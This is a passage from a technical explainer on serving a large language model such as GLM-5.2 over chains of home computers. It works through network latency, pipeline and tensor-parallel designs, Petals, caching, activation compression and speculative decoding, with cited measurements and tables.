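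Kim, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *SPD*, remove some of the all-reduces. In the layers they modify, each machine goes straight from attention to the feed-forward step using only its own part of the attention result, and one all-reduce at the end of the layer adds everything together. Some layers tolerate this better than others, so they measured each layer's sensitivity and modified the least sensitive first. With 70% of its layers modified and no retraining, Llama 2-70B ran 19.7% faster on eight chips with slowed-down links and lost 0.94 percentage points of accuracy. The method can remove at most half of the all-reduces. In a model with 78 layers, modifying 70% of them would leave 101 all-reduces, or 3 seconds per token at 30 milliseconds each. Modifying all of them would leave 78, or 2.3 seconds. Running attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, an older idea that a few models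 use, also halves the number of all-reduces.

In the Ladder-Residual design, Zhang and colleagues keep all the exchanges but stop waiting for each one. A transformer adds the result of each step, or module, to a running total. Each addition changes the total only slightly, so a module can start from the total as it stood one module earlier, while the latest all-reduce is still under way. On eight H100 chips, this made a 70-billion-weight model about 30% faster; removing communication entirely would have made it 43% faster. Prabhakar, Zhang and Wentzlaff (2024), in *Kraken*, had earlier redesigned the transformer so that exchanges could overlap with computing.

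The change had a small effect on quality. A model with 3.5 billion weights, trained from scratch with the change, scored 1.2 points lower on average than a standard one. Zhang and colleagues also converted the upper 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Its score on a set of school math problems dropped from 85% to 11%, then recovered fully after some retraining. When they converted 20 layers, the retrained model remained worse than the original.

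Overlapping computation with communication works in a data center because the two take about the same time. On a home network, the machines would finish the next module in well under a millisecond and then wait for the rest of the 30 milliseconds. Overlapping would still halve the total wait to 2.3 seconds, because two exchanges could be in transit at once.

The company Kog takes this further with a method it calls delayed tensor parallelism. Each machine uses its own results immediately and the other machines' results several modules later. Kog trained a model with 2.3 billion weights this way, with a delay of two modules, and reports 3,000 tokens per second for a single user on eight AMD data-center chips. At that speed, each of the model's 30 modules takes about 11 microseconds, so covering a 30-millisecond round trip would require a delay of about 2,700 modules. A two-module delay allows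 three exchanges to be in transit at the same time, but a 78-layer model on home connections would still spend 1.6 seconds per token waiting.

Longer delays would help, but there is a limit to how long machines can work without communicating. Kog's *Delayed Tensor Parallelism for Faster Transformer Inference* reports that training a model with no communication between machines "heavily degrades performance". Converting an existing model is hard even with the shortest delay. *Affinity-Aware Sharding for Delayed Tensor Parallelism* (de Reynal, 2026) reports a simulation of four devices with a delay of one module on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The original model's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 12.8. After a short retraining, the converted model reached 19.2 with the usual division of the weights, and 17.0 when de Reynal placed closely related parts on the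 same device.

The largest reduction comes from Apple's *Parallel Track Transformers* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which divides the model into eight narrower transformers, called tracks, that run side by side and combine their activations only once every few layers. A standard model with L layers needs 2L all-reduces, while this design needs L/D, where D is the number of layers between exchanges. Setting D to 8 therefore cuts the number of all-reduces to a sixteenth. Apple has used a mixture-of-experts version of the design in the models it runs on its own servers.

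Larger models seem to tolerate this well. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and compared them with standard ones. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smallest model (6 billion weights) scored 36% with D = 8, compared with 56% for the standard version. The largest (30 billion) scored 61.5%, compared with 63.0%, and on school math problems it scored 49%, compared with 52%. Nobody has published a test of the design on long reasoning, where small errors might add up, with a model near the size of GLM-5.2.

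The table applies each design to a 78-layer model, assuming a 30-millisecond round trip. Two exchanges in transit at the same time count as one wait.

| Design | Waits per token | Network time per token | Tokens per second at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tensor parallelism | 156 | 4.7 s | 0.2 |
| Sync-point drop in 70% of layers | 101 | 3.0 s | 0.3 |
| Sync-point drop in all layers | 78 | 2.3 s | 0.4 |
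| Ladder-Residual | 78 | 2.3 s | 0.4 |
| Delayed tensor parallelism, two modules | 52 | 1.6 s | 0.6 |
| Parallel tracks, D = 8 | 10 | 0.3 s | 3.3 |

Only parallel tracks come close to reading speed. With D = 13, the model would need six exchanges per token and could write about five tokens per second, if its quality did not drop. A pool within one city, with a round trip of 10 milliseconds, could reach about ten tokens per second with D = 8, which would be fast enough for chat. But a sensible minimum for reasoning is 30 tokens per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per token, enough for only one 30-millisecond exchange. The tracks would then be almost separate models, close to the case in which Kog found heavy losses.

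Using this design would also require training a very large model from scratch, since Wang and colleagues offer no way to convert an existing one. With eight tracks, a model the size of GLM-5.2 would need eight machines with at least 54 GB of memory each. Adding more tracks would make each track narrower, with unknown effects on quality.

Eight machines of that size could instead run the existing GLM-5.2 as a pipeline, without retraining it. With one transfer per machine, each token would need eight one-way trips of 15 milliseconds, or 0.12 seconds. That is less than half the network time of the parallel-track model.

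## How fast does a chain of home machines answer one user?

In a pipeline of 20 machines, each token needs 20 network transfers, far fewer than the 156 exchanges tensor parallelism needs. But the transfers and the computing still happen one step after another. In plain decoding, which produces one token per pass without guessing later tokens, the time per token is therefore the sum of all the transfer and computing times.

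### Adding up the trip

Let d₁ be the time a message takes to get from the first machine to the second, d₂ from the second to the third, and so on. The last of these, d_N, is the trip from the last machine back to the first, which can't start the next pass until it has the new token. Let c₁ to c_N be the time each machine spends on its own layers. Then

time per token = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) + (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

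None of these times overlap in a single conversation.

Suppose all the machines are equally fast and every transfer takes the same time d. If one machine would need C seconds to compute a token, each of N machines needs C/N, and the N shares add up to C again. The formula becomes

time per token = N × d + C

A longer chain has more memory, but once the model fits in the pool's graphics memory, adding another machine of the same speed only makes each conversation slower. The computing takes as long as before, and each extra machine adds another d. A faster machine can help by taking over layers from a slow one. Extra machines also help if the model didn't fit before, because the cards had to load weights from main memory or disk for every token.

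Prime Intellect calculates the maximum speed of a two-machine chain, the shortest possible. If each transfer takes 100 milliseconds, each token spends 0.2 seconds on the network, so the pair can generate at most 5 tokens per second even if computing takes no time. A single H100 could in theory generate 121 tokens per second with Llama-2 13B. The assumed 100 milliseconds each way is pessimistic for most pairs of homes. Each token needs one round trip, which takes 70 to 110 milliseconds between homes in New York and Los Angeles and limits that pair to 9 to 14 tokens per second.

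Late messages slow a pipeline less than an all-reduce, where every machine waits for the slowest. If 5% of transfers arrive 50 milliseconds late, a chain of 20 machines takes an average of 50 milliseconds longer per token.

### Does the formula match measurements?

Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, tested pipelines of Intel laptops on a Wi-Fi network. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, also fits on one laptop, which allows a direct comparison. One laptop generated 24.5 tokens per second, and two generated 16.3. The single laptop took 41 milliseconds per token. With two laptops, computation alone took 42 milliseconds, so splitting the model saved no computing time. The network added 6 milliseconds and software overhead added 13.

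They also ran the model on three laptops and artificially delayed the traffic between them. Each token had to cross two links in both directions, so the formula predicts that the time per token grows by four times the added one-way delay.

| Added one-way delay | Tokens per second | Time per token | Increase, as a multiple of the added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 12.53 | 80 ms | |
| 10 ms | 8.18 | 122 ms | 4.2 |
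| 50 ms | 3.28 | 305 ms | 4.5 |
| 100 ms | 2.01 | 498 ms | 4.2 |

The formula fits these results well. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam write that each token needs four full round trips, but that would have added 800 milliseconds in the last row instead of 418. The formula fits a second test, with two laptops, less well. The time per token grew by almost three times the added delay, while the formula predicts twice the delay. That test inserted pauses in the software instead of delaying the traffic, which may explain the difference.

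### GLM-5.2 on consumer cards

The 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 takes up 433 GB, or about 5.6 GB per layer. The total is hard to reduce much without using fewer bits per weight. According to FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, there is one 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, and the 4-bit weights and scaling factors together would take up 418 GB.

A card also needs space for its share of the KV cache and for the software's working data. A 24 GB card therefore has room for four layers and a 32 GB card for five, so the chain needs 20 of the smaller cards or 16 of the larger ones. The KV cache takes up little space because each machine stores it only for its own layers. For four layers, it takes 4.6 KB per token, or 46 MB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens.

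The table assumes that each transfer takes 25 milliseconds, as it would between two homes in the same region with 20 Mb/s of upload. It assumes that computing takes 75 milliseconds, the time a good gaming card needs to read the active weights when many of them are stored at 16 bits.

| Cards | Layers per card | Network time per token | Tokens per second, network alone | Tokens per second with computing | Time for 10,000 tokens |
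|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with 24 GB | 4 | 0.50 s | 2.0 | 1.7 | 96 minutes |
| 16 with 32 GB | 5 | 0.40 s | 2.5 | 2.1 | 79 minutes |
| 6 with 96 GB | 13 | 0.15 s | 6.7 | 4.4 | 38 minutes |

Faster gaming cards would hardly speed up the 20-card chain, since 87% of the time goes to the network. More memory per card would help a lot, because the number of machines is roughly the size of the model divided by the memory of one card, so doubling the memory halves the number of transfers. A chain of six 96 GB workstation cards comes close to reading speed, but few people have such a card at home.

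The computing time in the table is probably too low. *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports 6.28 tokens per second, or 159 milliseconds per token, from a chain of four small desktop computers in one room. Their memory delivers 273 GB per second, so reading 20 GB of weights takes 73 milliseconds. About half the time therefore went to something other than reading weights, even with almost no network delay.

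A test from June 2026 used the six-card arrangement over the internet. In *Shard*, an open-source project, the developer leyten describes running GLM-5.2 on six 96 GB cards across several US states, with 13 layers on each card. A seventh machine, the coordinator, held no layers but started each pass and received the result. Plain decoding produced 1.87 tokens per second, less than half the 4.4 in the table. (The project later reached about 30 by guessing tokens in advance.)

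Part of the difference comes from the route, because the early version seems to have passed each result back through the whole chain, making 12 transfers per token instead of the table's six. Measured round trips between machines ranged from 22 to 75 milliseconds, so 12 one-way trips would take 0.13 to 0.45 of the 0.53 seconds per token. Computing and software overhead must account for the rest. Conditions were also easier than in most homes, because the machines had ports open to incoming connections. Shard could not yet get through home routers that block such connections.

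### Petals, 2022 to 2023

The idea of running a large model on volunteers' machines goes back to Petals, a project of the BigScience research workshop. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system with BLOOM-176B, an open model that BigScience had trained. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) described a later version in more detail and added tests with Llama 2 70B.

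In Petals, the user's computer (the client) converts tokens to activations and picks each new token, while other people's machines (the servers) run the model's layers. Each server holds a block of consecutive layers and lists them, with its measured speed, in a directory that the participants store jointly.

To find a chain, the client pings the servers to measure the delay to each. It then looks for the fastest route from the first layer to the last, counting each server's computing time and network delay for every block of layers along the way. In the 2023 version, the client keeps updating this route in the background, so it can quickly find another when a server leaves. The client measures only its own delay to each server, although the delay between servers also matters when they pass activations directly to each other. In practice, servers that are all close to the client can't be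 very far from each other.

At 16 bits per weight, BLOOM takes up 352 GB and would need 44 cards with 8 GB of memory each. The developers reduced that to 22 cards by storing the weights at 8 bits. Using half as many cards halved the network delay and made it less likely that a machine in the chain would fail.

Borzunov and colleagues tested the system using software to limit bandwidth and add delay. The table gives tokens per second for one user with short texts. The delays are round-trip times.

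| Model and servers | 1 Gb/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mb/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mb/s, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B on 3 servers (T4 cards) | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.57 |
| BLOOM-176B on 3 servers (A100 cards) | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| BLOOM-176B on 12 virtual servers | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.57 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth reduced the speed by at most 3%. Raising the delay reduced it by 26% to 31% with three servers and by 54% with twelve. Longer texts of 2,048 tokens made little difference.

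These results are another check on the formula. With three servers and a client, a token makes four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, which should add about 0.2 seconds. The measured increases were 0.20 seconds for Llama 2 and 0.21 for BLOOM. With 12 servers, the measured increase was 0.95 seconds, more than the 0.65 the formula predicts but less than the roughly 1.2 expected if every server had returned its output through the client, which would have taken 24 trips.

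The most realistic test ran BLOOM on 14 servers in Europe and North America that belonged to individuals and university labs. The servers had a mix of gaming and workstation graphics cards and connected at 100 to 1,000 Mb/s, and four were behind firewalls. BLOOM generated 0.83 tokens per second, close to the "about one step per second" that Petals became known for. The alternative at the time was to keep the weights in one computer's main memory and load them onto its graphics card for every token, which would have produced only 0.18 tokens per second even on ideal hardware.

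BLOOM is a dense model, which made computing slow. With 12 servers, each token took 0.8 seconds even with almost no network delay. GLM-5.2 uses less than a quarter as many weights per token. A similar chain would compute its tokens faster, but network delay would take up a larger share of the time.

Petals ran later models faster. The project's website, BigScience's *Petals*, lists speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon 180B, but doesn't specify the hardware or the distances between machines. These speeds are about as fast as people read, which was enough for a chatbot in 2023 but is slow for long reasoning.

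The public Petals network has probably shut down or shrunk to very little, though it is hard to be sure. Yandex Research's *Petals* notes that a volunteer platform works only if there are enough graphics cards to handle the requests. The developers have stopped updating the software. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, dates the last change to the code to September 2024, and SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop* listed the project as inactive in 2026, with no new bug reports or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. In July 2026, the website showed only an error message where it should list the top contributors, but this is weaker evidence because the message may be placeholder text that appears until the list loads. The newest models on the site are from the Llama 3.1 family of 2024.

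Researchers still use the software on their own machines. Chen, Duan and colleagues ran a 30-billion-weight model with it on three RTX 5090 gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania (*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, 2026). The network took up 56.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% when the machines were in one data center. Those figures are for a batch of 32 requests. Sending 32 activations at once takes much longer than sending one, so for a single user nearly all of the network time would be delay.

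### Choosing the order and the region

A pool can reduce its delay without new hardware by ordering its machines by location. Suppose 10 of 20 machines are near New York and 10 near Los Angeles, with 25 milliseconds per transfer within a region and 50 between regions. A token that visits all the New York machines before going to Los Angeles crosses the country twice, including the return trip, compared with about 10 or 11 times if the order is random.

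| Arrangement of 20 machines | Network time per token | Tokens per second at most |
|---|---|---|
| All in one region | 0.50 s | 2.0 |
| Two coasts, one coast after the other | 0.55 s | 1.8 |
| Two coasts, random order | 0.76 s | 1.3 |
| Two coasts, alternating | 1.00 s | 1.0 |

If the machines are in a good order, a chain that spans both coasts needs only 10% more network time than one that stays in a single region. That matters for a pool that can't find 20 suitable machines close together.

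Finding a good order is easy for a small pool. Six machines can form a ring in only 120 ways, so software can try them all. Twenty machines have over 10¹⁷ possible orders, but standard route-planning methods quickly find one close to the best. A machine's position determines which layers it holds, so moving it means loading different weights, and 22 GB takes about 15 minutes to download at 200 Mb/s. It is therefore better to measure the delays before assigning the layers.

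BloomBee, software by Chen and colleagues, can skip a machine with a slow connection by assigning it no layers. It also moves part of the KV cache to main memory, so each graphics card can hold more layers and the chain needs fewer machines. Moving the cache would do little for GLM-5.2 with a single user, because one user's cache takes up only a small part of each card's memory.

The location of the coordinator, the machine that starts each pass, affects speed too. leyten also ran gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on three RTX 4090 cards in different states. The coordinator was on the other side of the country from the cards, so every token made two long trips. Moving it closer reduced the time around the ring from 174 to 102 milliseconds. With plain decoding, that would raise the maximum speed from 5.7 to 9.8 tokens per second. The coordinator held none of the model's layers, so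 moving it didn't require moving any weights.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gain for a model split between a local graphics card and a rented one. The network round trip took 64% of the time per token, and switching to a rented server with a shorter delay raised plain decoding from 7.8 to 10.9 tokens per second. Most of an earlier gain, from 1.4 to 7.8 tokens per second, came from sending data in a more compact form and keeping one connection open instead of making a new web request for each token.

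### Returning results directly

The formula applies when the last machine sends the new token straight back to the first. Some software instead sends it back through every machine in the chain, because those connections are already open. A chain of N machines then needs 2(N − 1) transfers instead of N. For 20 machines at 25 milliseconds each, that is 38 transfers and 0.95 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for a direct return.

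Shard's coordinator is an extra stop, so its six-card chain needed 12 transfers with the old route and seven with a direct return. The direct return raised the speed from 1.99 to 2.94 tokens per second in a version that already guessed some tokens in advance. It cut transfers by 42% and the time per token by 32%, about what one would expect if the network caused most of the delay.

Petals had a comparable problem because, in its basic design, each server returned its output to the client, which forwarded it to the next server. Borzunov and colleagues found it more efficient for a server to send its output to the next server and the client at the same time. The client still gets the copy it needs in case a server drops out, but the next server no longer waits for the output to pass through the client.

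The last machine should also send back as little as possible. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam found that returning the scores for the whole vocabulary took about 500 KB per token. They reduced this to 8 bytes by returning only the best-scoring token and its score. GLM-5.2's 154,880 scores would take 620 KB at 32 bits each. Sending them at 20 Mb/s would take a quarter of a second, as long as ten ordinary transfers.

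With a direct return and all 20 machines in one city on good fiber, a transfer might take 5 milliseconds. Each token would then take 0.1 seconds on the network and 0.075 seconds of computing, so GLM-5.2 would write 5.7 tokens per second. A chain of six 96 GB cards in the same city would reach 9.5 tokens per second. To reach 30 tokens per second, a sensible minimum for reasoning, the 20-machine chain would need transfers of less than 1.7 milliseconds even if computing took no time. A cable modem can take longer than that just to get a time slot for sending.

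## When does upload speed become the limit?

For one user and one token at a time, a faster connection would hardly help the 20-machine chain, because delay accounts for 20 of the 25 milliseconds per transfer. Messages with more tokens take longer to send, but the delay stays the same. The two are equal when

tokens per message = delay × bandwidth / size of one activation

GLM-5.2's activations are 12 KB per token. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, uploading them takes as long as the delay when there are about four tokens at 20 Mb/s, or about 200 tokens at 1 Gb/s. Most prompts are longer than four tokens, and many are longer than 200.

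### Sending a long prompt

During prefill, every token of the prompt has to cross every boundary between machines.

| Tokens | Data at each boundary | 20 Mb/s | 100 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 KB | 5 ms | 1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 1,000 | 12 MB | 4.9 s | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |
| 10,000 | 123 MB | 49 s | 9.8 s | 1.0 s |
| 100,000 | 1.2 GB | 8.2 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.8 s |
| 1 million | 12 GB | 82 minutes | 16 minutes | 98 s |

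When Borzunov and colleagues cut the bandwidth between their 12 virtual servers from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s, decoding didn't slow down, but throughput for passes over a batch of 64 sequences dropped from 180 to 67 tokens per second.

*PipeAxes* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, sends two lists of numbers per token, which the next layer immediately adds together. Adding them before sending halves the traffic without reducing quality.

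If each machine waited for the whole 100,000-token prompt before starting, the 19 transfers in a 20-machine chain would happen one after another and take 2.6 hours at 20 Mb/s. Splitting the prompt into chunks avoids this. While the first machine sends one chunk, it computes the next, and the second machine starts on each chunk as soon as it arrives. After a short time all 19 links are busy at once. If computing is faster than sending, then

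time = (chunks + links − 1) × time to send one chunk

Chen and colleagues use a formula of this form to plan how BloomBee handles batches of requests.

| Tokens per chunk | Chunks | Time for 100,000 tokens at 20 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.6 hours |
| 2,048 | 49 | 11.2 minutes |
| 512 | 196 | 9.0 minutes |
| 128 | 782 | 8.4 minutes |

On a single machine, splitting a prompt into chunks doesn't make it finish sooner. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) explains that chunking is used there to keep other users' conversations from stalling, and that the chunked prompt finishes slightly later.

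Small chunks also slow down computing, because each machine has to read its weights again for every chunk. Guo and colleagues split a batch of 4,096 tokens into chunks of 128 and found that this made computing take almost seven times as long on a mixture-of-experts model. For GLM-5.2, 128 tokens with randomly chosen experts would need 98% of the experts in a layer, so a machine with four layers would read nearly all of its 22 GB of weights. That takes about 33 milliseconds on a good gaming card. At 20 Mb/s the chunk takes 630 milliseconds to send, so the extra reading makes no difference. At 1 Gb/s it takes only 13 milliseconds, less than the reading takes, so chunks of 512 tokens or more would be better.

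With small chunks, the total time is close to what the slowest link needs for the whole prompt. One home with 10 Mb/s of upload would make everyone wait over 16 minutes. If the pool has only one such home, putting it at the end of the chain avoids this delay, because the last machine receives the whole prompt but sends back only the chosen token.

Upload speed becomes the limit when a machine computes activations faster than its connection can send them. A 20 Mb/s upload carries about 200 activations per second. *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports that four small desktops processed prompts at 476 to 535 tokens per second with a slightly reduced version of the model. Sending activations at that rate takes about 50 Mb/s. Gaming cards in a pipeline need much faster connections because each card computes only four layers. As a rough estimate, those layers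 need 4 billion operations per token, so a card that manages 50 trillion operations per second could process 12,000 tokens per second and fill a 1.2 Gb/s connection.

Transfers also limited a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When Guo and colleagues ran it with unmodified vLLM on two machines over a 250 Mb/s link, the graphics cards spent 81% to 89% of the time waiting for data. The link performed far below its rated speed when it lost packets, because the standard internet protocol, TCP, sends data more slowly after each loss. Losing 0.3% of packets cut output from 189 to 42 tokens per second. Spreading the data over several connections and sending small urgent messages twice raised output to 90 tokens per second.

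### What caching saves, and why coding agents suffer most

The pool doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for a follow-up question. Each machine can keep the KV cache for its own layers, so only the new tokens pass through the chain. The user has to return to the same machines, because others don't have the cache. Commercial services face the same problem on a smaller scale, and Baseten's *How we built the world’s fastest API for GLM-5.2* lists cache-aware routing among its optimizations.

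Suppose a coding agent's conversation has reached 64,000 tokens, of which 6,400 are new. Sending the whole conversation across each boundary would take 5.2 minutes at 20 Mb/s, since it comes to 786 MB, but with the cache only the new tokens have to be sent, which takes 31 seconds. A 400-token reply at 1.7 tokens per second then takes almost four minutes, so decoding is the bottleneck again. But if guessing tokens in advance raised the speed to 30 tokens per second, the reply would take 13 seconds, less than half the time needed to send the new tokens.

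Coding agents process far more tokens than they generate. In *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark*, a developer reports a session with 3.2 million prompt tokens and 16,600 generated tokens, a ratio of 192 to 1. Most of the prompt tokens came from tool descriptions and the growing conversation. Sending all 3.2 million tokens through a pool would transfer 39 GB across each boundary, which would take 4.4 hours to upload at 20 Mb/s. If caching avoided 90% of that, the upload would still take 26 minutes.

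Caching doesn't help with new text, and an agent keeps adding it by opening files, searching and running tests. A 5,000-token file adds 61 MB at each boundary, which takes 25 seconds to upload on a 20 Mb/s link. The cache is also easy to lose. Each cached record depends on all the tokens before it, so if an agent summarizes the early part of its history, the pool has to reprocess everything after the change. When a machine drops out, its part of the cache is lost. In Petals, the client stores the activations it sent to each server and resends them to a replacement. For a 100,000-token conversation with GLM-5.2, resending them from the user's home would take another eight minutes.

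### Guessed tokens and additional users

Speculative decoding adds traffic, because every guess has its own activation, including those the model later rejects. The message at each boundary therefore grows to

conversations × tokens checked per conversation × size of one activation

The four DGX Sparks checked four guesses along with the current token and produced 3.0 to 3.2 tokens per pass. In a home chain with 20 Mb/s of upload, sending five activations would take 25 milliseconds, compared with 5 for one, which would raise the total time for each transfer from 25 to 45 milliseconds. At three tokens per pass, network time per token would fall by only 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds. With 1 Gb/s of upload, it would fall by two-thirds.

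Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth below which guessing does more harm than good. Without the terms for computing time, their formula is

break-even bandwidth = B × (N − a) × D / ((a − 1) × t)

where B is the number of conversations in the batch, N the tokens checked for each, a the average number gained, D the size of one activation and t the delay per transfer. With N = 5, a = 3 and a delay of 20 milliseconds, GLM-5.2 needs about 5 Mb/s for one conversation. That leaves plenty of room on a 20 Mb/s connection. Eight conversations need 39 Mb/s and 32 need 157 Mb/s, so a line that is good enough for one user becomes too slow when the pool batches more than about four.

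BloomBee's experiments ran a 30-billion-weight model on three machines with 32 requests in a batch. The software guessed a tree of possible continuations and discarded 60% of the guesses after the first machine. On a 45 Gb/s network, guessing raised the total speed from 104 to 117 tokens per second. At 500 Mb/s it made almost no difference (102 and 103), and at 250 Mb/s it reduced the speed from 95 to 75. BloomBee switches guessing off when the connection is slower than the break-even speed.

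Plain decoding for several users also adds traffic, though less. A batch of 32 GLM-5.2 conversations sends 393 KB per transfer, which takes 157 milliseconds at 20 Mb/s. To keep one user's long prompt from delaying the others, Guo and colleagues split long transfers into 32 KB pieces and send short messages between them. Each piece takes 13 milliseconds to send at 20 Mb/s. They tested a four-stage pipeline on four cards in two machines with a 250 Mb/s link. In that test, 95% of short requests received their first token within about half a second, compared with 8.3 seconds for a version with fixed chunks of 4,096 tokens.

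### Compressing activations

Ordinary file compression does not work well on activations, because the last digits of each number look random. BloomBee gets better results by separating each 16-bit number into two bytes. The byte with the sign and rough size repeats often, while the other hardly repeats. In a test on activations from LLaMA-13B, this reduced the data to 46% of its original size, compared with 69% for the standard compressor ZSTD. With a 30-billion-weight model, the saving was smaller, from 416 to 313 KB per transfer. The receiver recovers every number exactly, so compression does not reduce quality. At 20 Mb/s, compression alone made BloomBee 18% faster.

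Rounding the numbers saves more, but careless rounding can degrade the output. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam used a simple method to round activations to 8 bits, and their model answered a question about the capital of France with a numbered list of four European capitals. Activations often contain a few values much larger than the rest. If the largest value is 100 and a single scale of 127 steps covers every value, each step is about 0.8, so a value of 0.3 rounds to zero. Petals avoided this by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, and Borzunov and colleagues noticed no loss of quality at 8 bits.

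Guo and colleagues reduce each number to 4 bits. They take groups of 64 numbers and apply a reversible transformation that spreads a large value over the whole group. In a group of four, for example, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). They then round the results to whole steps from −7 to 7, and the receiver reverses the transformation. They report that the data becomes 7.5 times smaller, but this includes the saving from sending one list per token instead of two. Compared with a single 16-bit list, the reduction is about 3.8 times.

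Qwen3-8B lost little quality. Its accuracy on school math problems fell from 90.3% to 89.8%, and its accuracy on general knowledge questions stayed at about 75%. But the tests split the model into at most four stages, and a 20-machine chain would round the activations 19 times. *ResBM* (2026) cites earlier work in which such errors accumulated across layers during training. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on a long chain running a model like GLM-5.2.

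| Format | Per token in GLM-5.2 | 100,000 tokens at 20 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Two 16-bit lists | 24.6 KB | 16 minutes |
| One 16-bit list | 12.3 KB | 8.2 minutes |
| BloomBee's lossless compression | 5.7–9.2 KB | 3.8–6.1 minutes |
| 8 bits, in blocks | about 6.2 KB | 4.1 minutes |
| 4 bits, with transformation | 3.3 KB | 2.2 minutes |

The table assumes that BloomBee's method works as well on GLM-5.2 as on the older models. For plain decoding, even the 4-bit format would raise the 20-card chain's speed only from 1.7 to 2.0 tokens per second.

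The data that existing models send between machines probably can't be compressed much below 4 bits per number. In *Communication-Aware Model Distributed Inference via Latent Representation Compression*, Gholami, Davarakis and colleagues (2026) sent only the largest values between the parts of an image-recognition model. Accuracy declined gradually until they sent less than about a tenth of the data, and then collapsed. Training a model to send less data between machines allows much more compression. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-weight model that sends 32 numbers instead of 2,048 and learned only slightly more slowly than when it sent more numbers. A 64-fold reduction would get a 100,000-token prompt across a 20 Mb/s link in 8 seconds, but it would require training a new model of GLM-5.2's size.

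### Downloading the weights

Before a pool can answer anything, each machine has to download the weights for its own layers.

| Card | Share of the 4-bit model | 100 Mb/s | 200 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB, 4 layers | 22 GB | 29 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 32 GB, 5 layers | 28 GB | 37 minutes | 19 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 96 GB, 13 layers | 72 GB | 96 minutes | 48 minutes | 10 minutes |

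These times assume the machines download from a public host with enough capacity. Getting the weights from another member is much slower because that member's upload speed limits the transfer. At 20 Mb/s, 22 GB takes 2.4 hours, and one home would need two days to supply the entire model. Several members with copies of the same layers could shorten this by each sending a part.

A machine that keeps its share of the weights on disk only has to download it once, though starting up still takes time. The four DGX Sparks needed about ten and a half minutes to load roughly 105 GB each and prepare the software. Heavy use can also transfer more data than the download. A 24 GB card's share is as large as the activations for 1.8 million tokens, and without caching, the coding session would send activations for 3.2 million prompt tokens across each boundary.

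## Can guessing tokens in advance hide the network delay?

A pass through a chain of 20 home machines includes about 0.4 seconds of network delay, however many tokens the pass carries. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. If the average pass then produces three tokens instead of one, the network delay per token falls to a third.

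### How the large model checks guesses

Suppose the text so far is "Water boils at", and the draft model guesses that the next words are "100 degrees Fahrenheit at". The large model processes the guessed tokens together, as it would part of a prompt, and chooses its own token for each position.

| Text before this position | Guess | Large model's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at | 100 | 100 | accepted |
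| Water boils at 100 | degrees | degrees | accepted |
| Water boils at 100 degrees | Fahrenheit | Celsius | rejected, "Celsius" takes its place |
| Water boils at 100 degrees Fahrenheit | at | for | discarded |

The pass produces three tokens, "100 degrees Celsius". The last row is useless because the large model computed it from text containing the wrong word. If all four guesses had been right, the pass would have produced five tokens, since the large model also chooses the token after the last guess. When the first guess is wrong, the pass still produces one token, the same as plain decoding.

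Guessing doesn't change the answer, because the large model chooses every token itself, based only on text it has already confirmed. A bad draft model only makes the answer slower.

This example uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the token with the highest score. Most chat services instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the software needs a different rule for accepting guesses. Say the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 10%, while the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The software always accepts "dog", but accepts "cat" only two-thirds of the time (0.6 / 0.9) and otherwise replaces it with "dog". "Cat" then appears in 0.9 × 2/3 = 60% of cases and "dog" in 40%, which exactly matches the large model's probabilities.

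The large model can also make the guesses itself. GLM-5.2 has a small built-in module for this, and NVIDIA measured an average of 2.69 tokens per pass when the module made three guesses. Guessing can make a home pool more usable, but data centers also use the technique to run faster. vLLM describes it as standard for large mixture-of-experts models, and LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) reports more than 500 tokens per second with it for one conversation on eight B300 chips.

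### Waiting for each check

The simplest method sends a group of guesses around the chain and waits for the result before sending more. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, compare the time to write k tokens with and without guessing. With N machines, a delay of t₁ per link and a computing time of t₀ per token, the times are

without guessing: k × (t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁)

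with guessing: k × t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁

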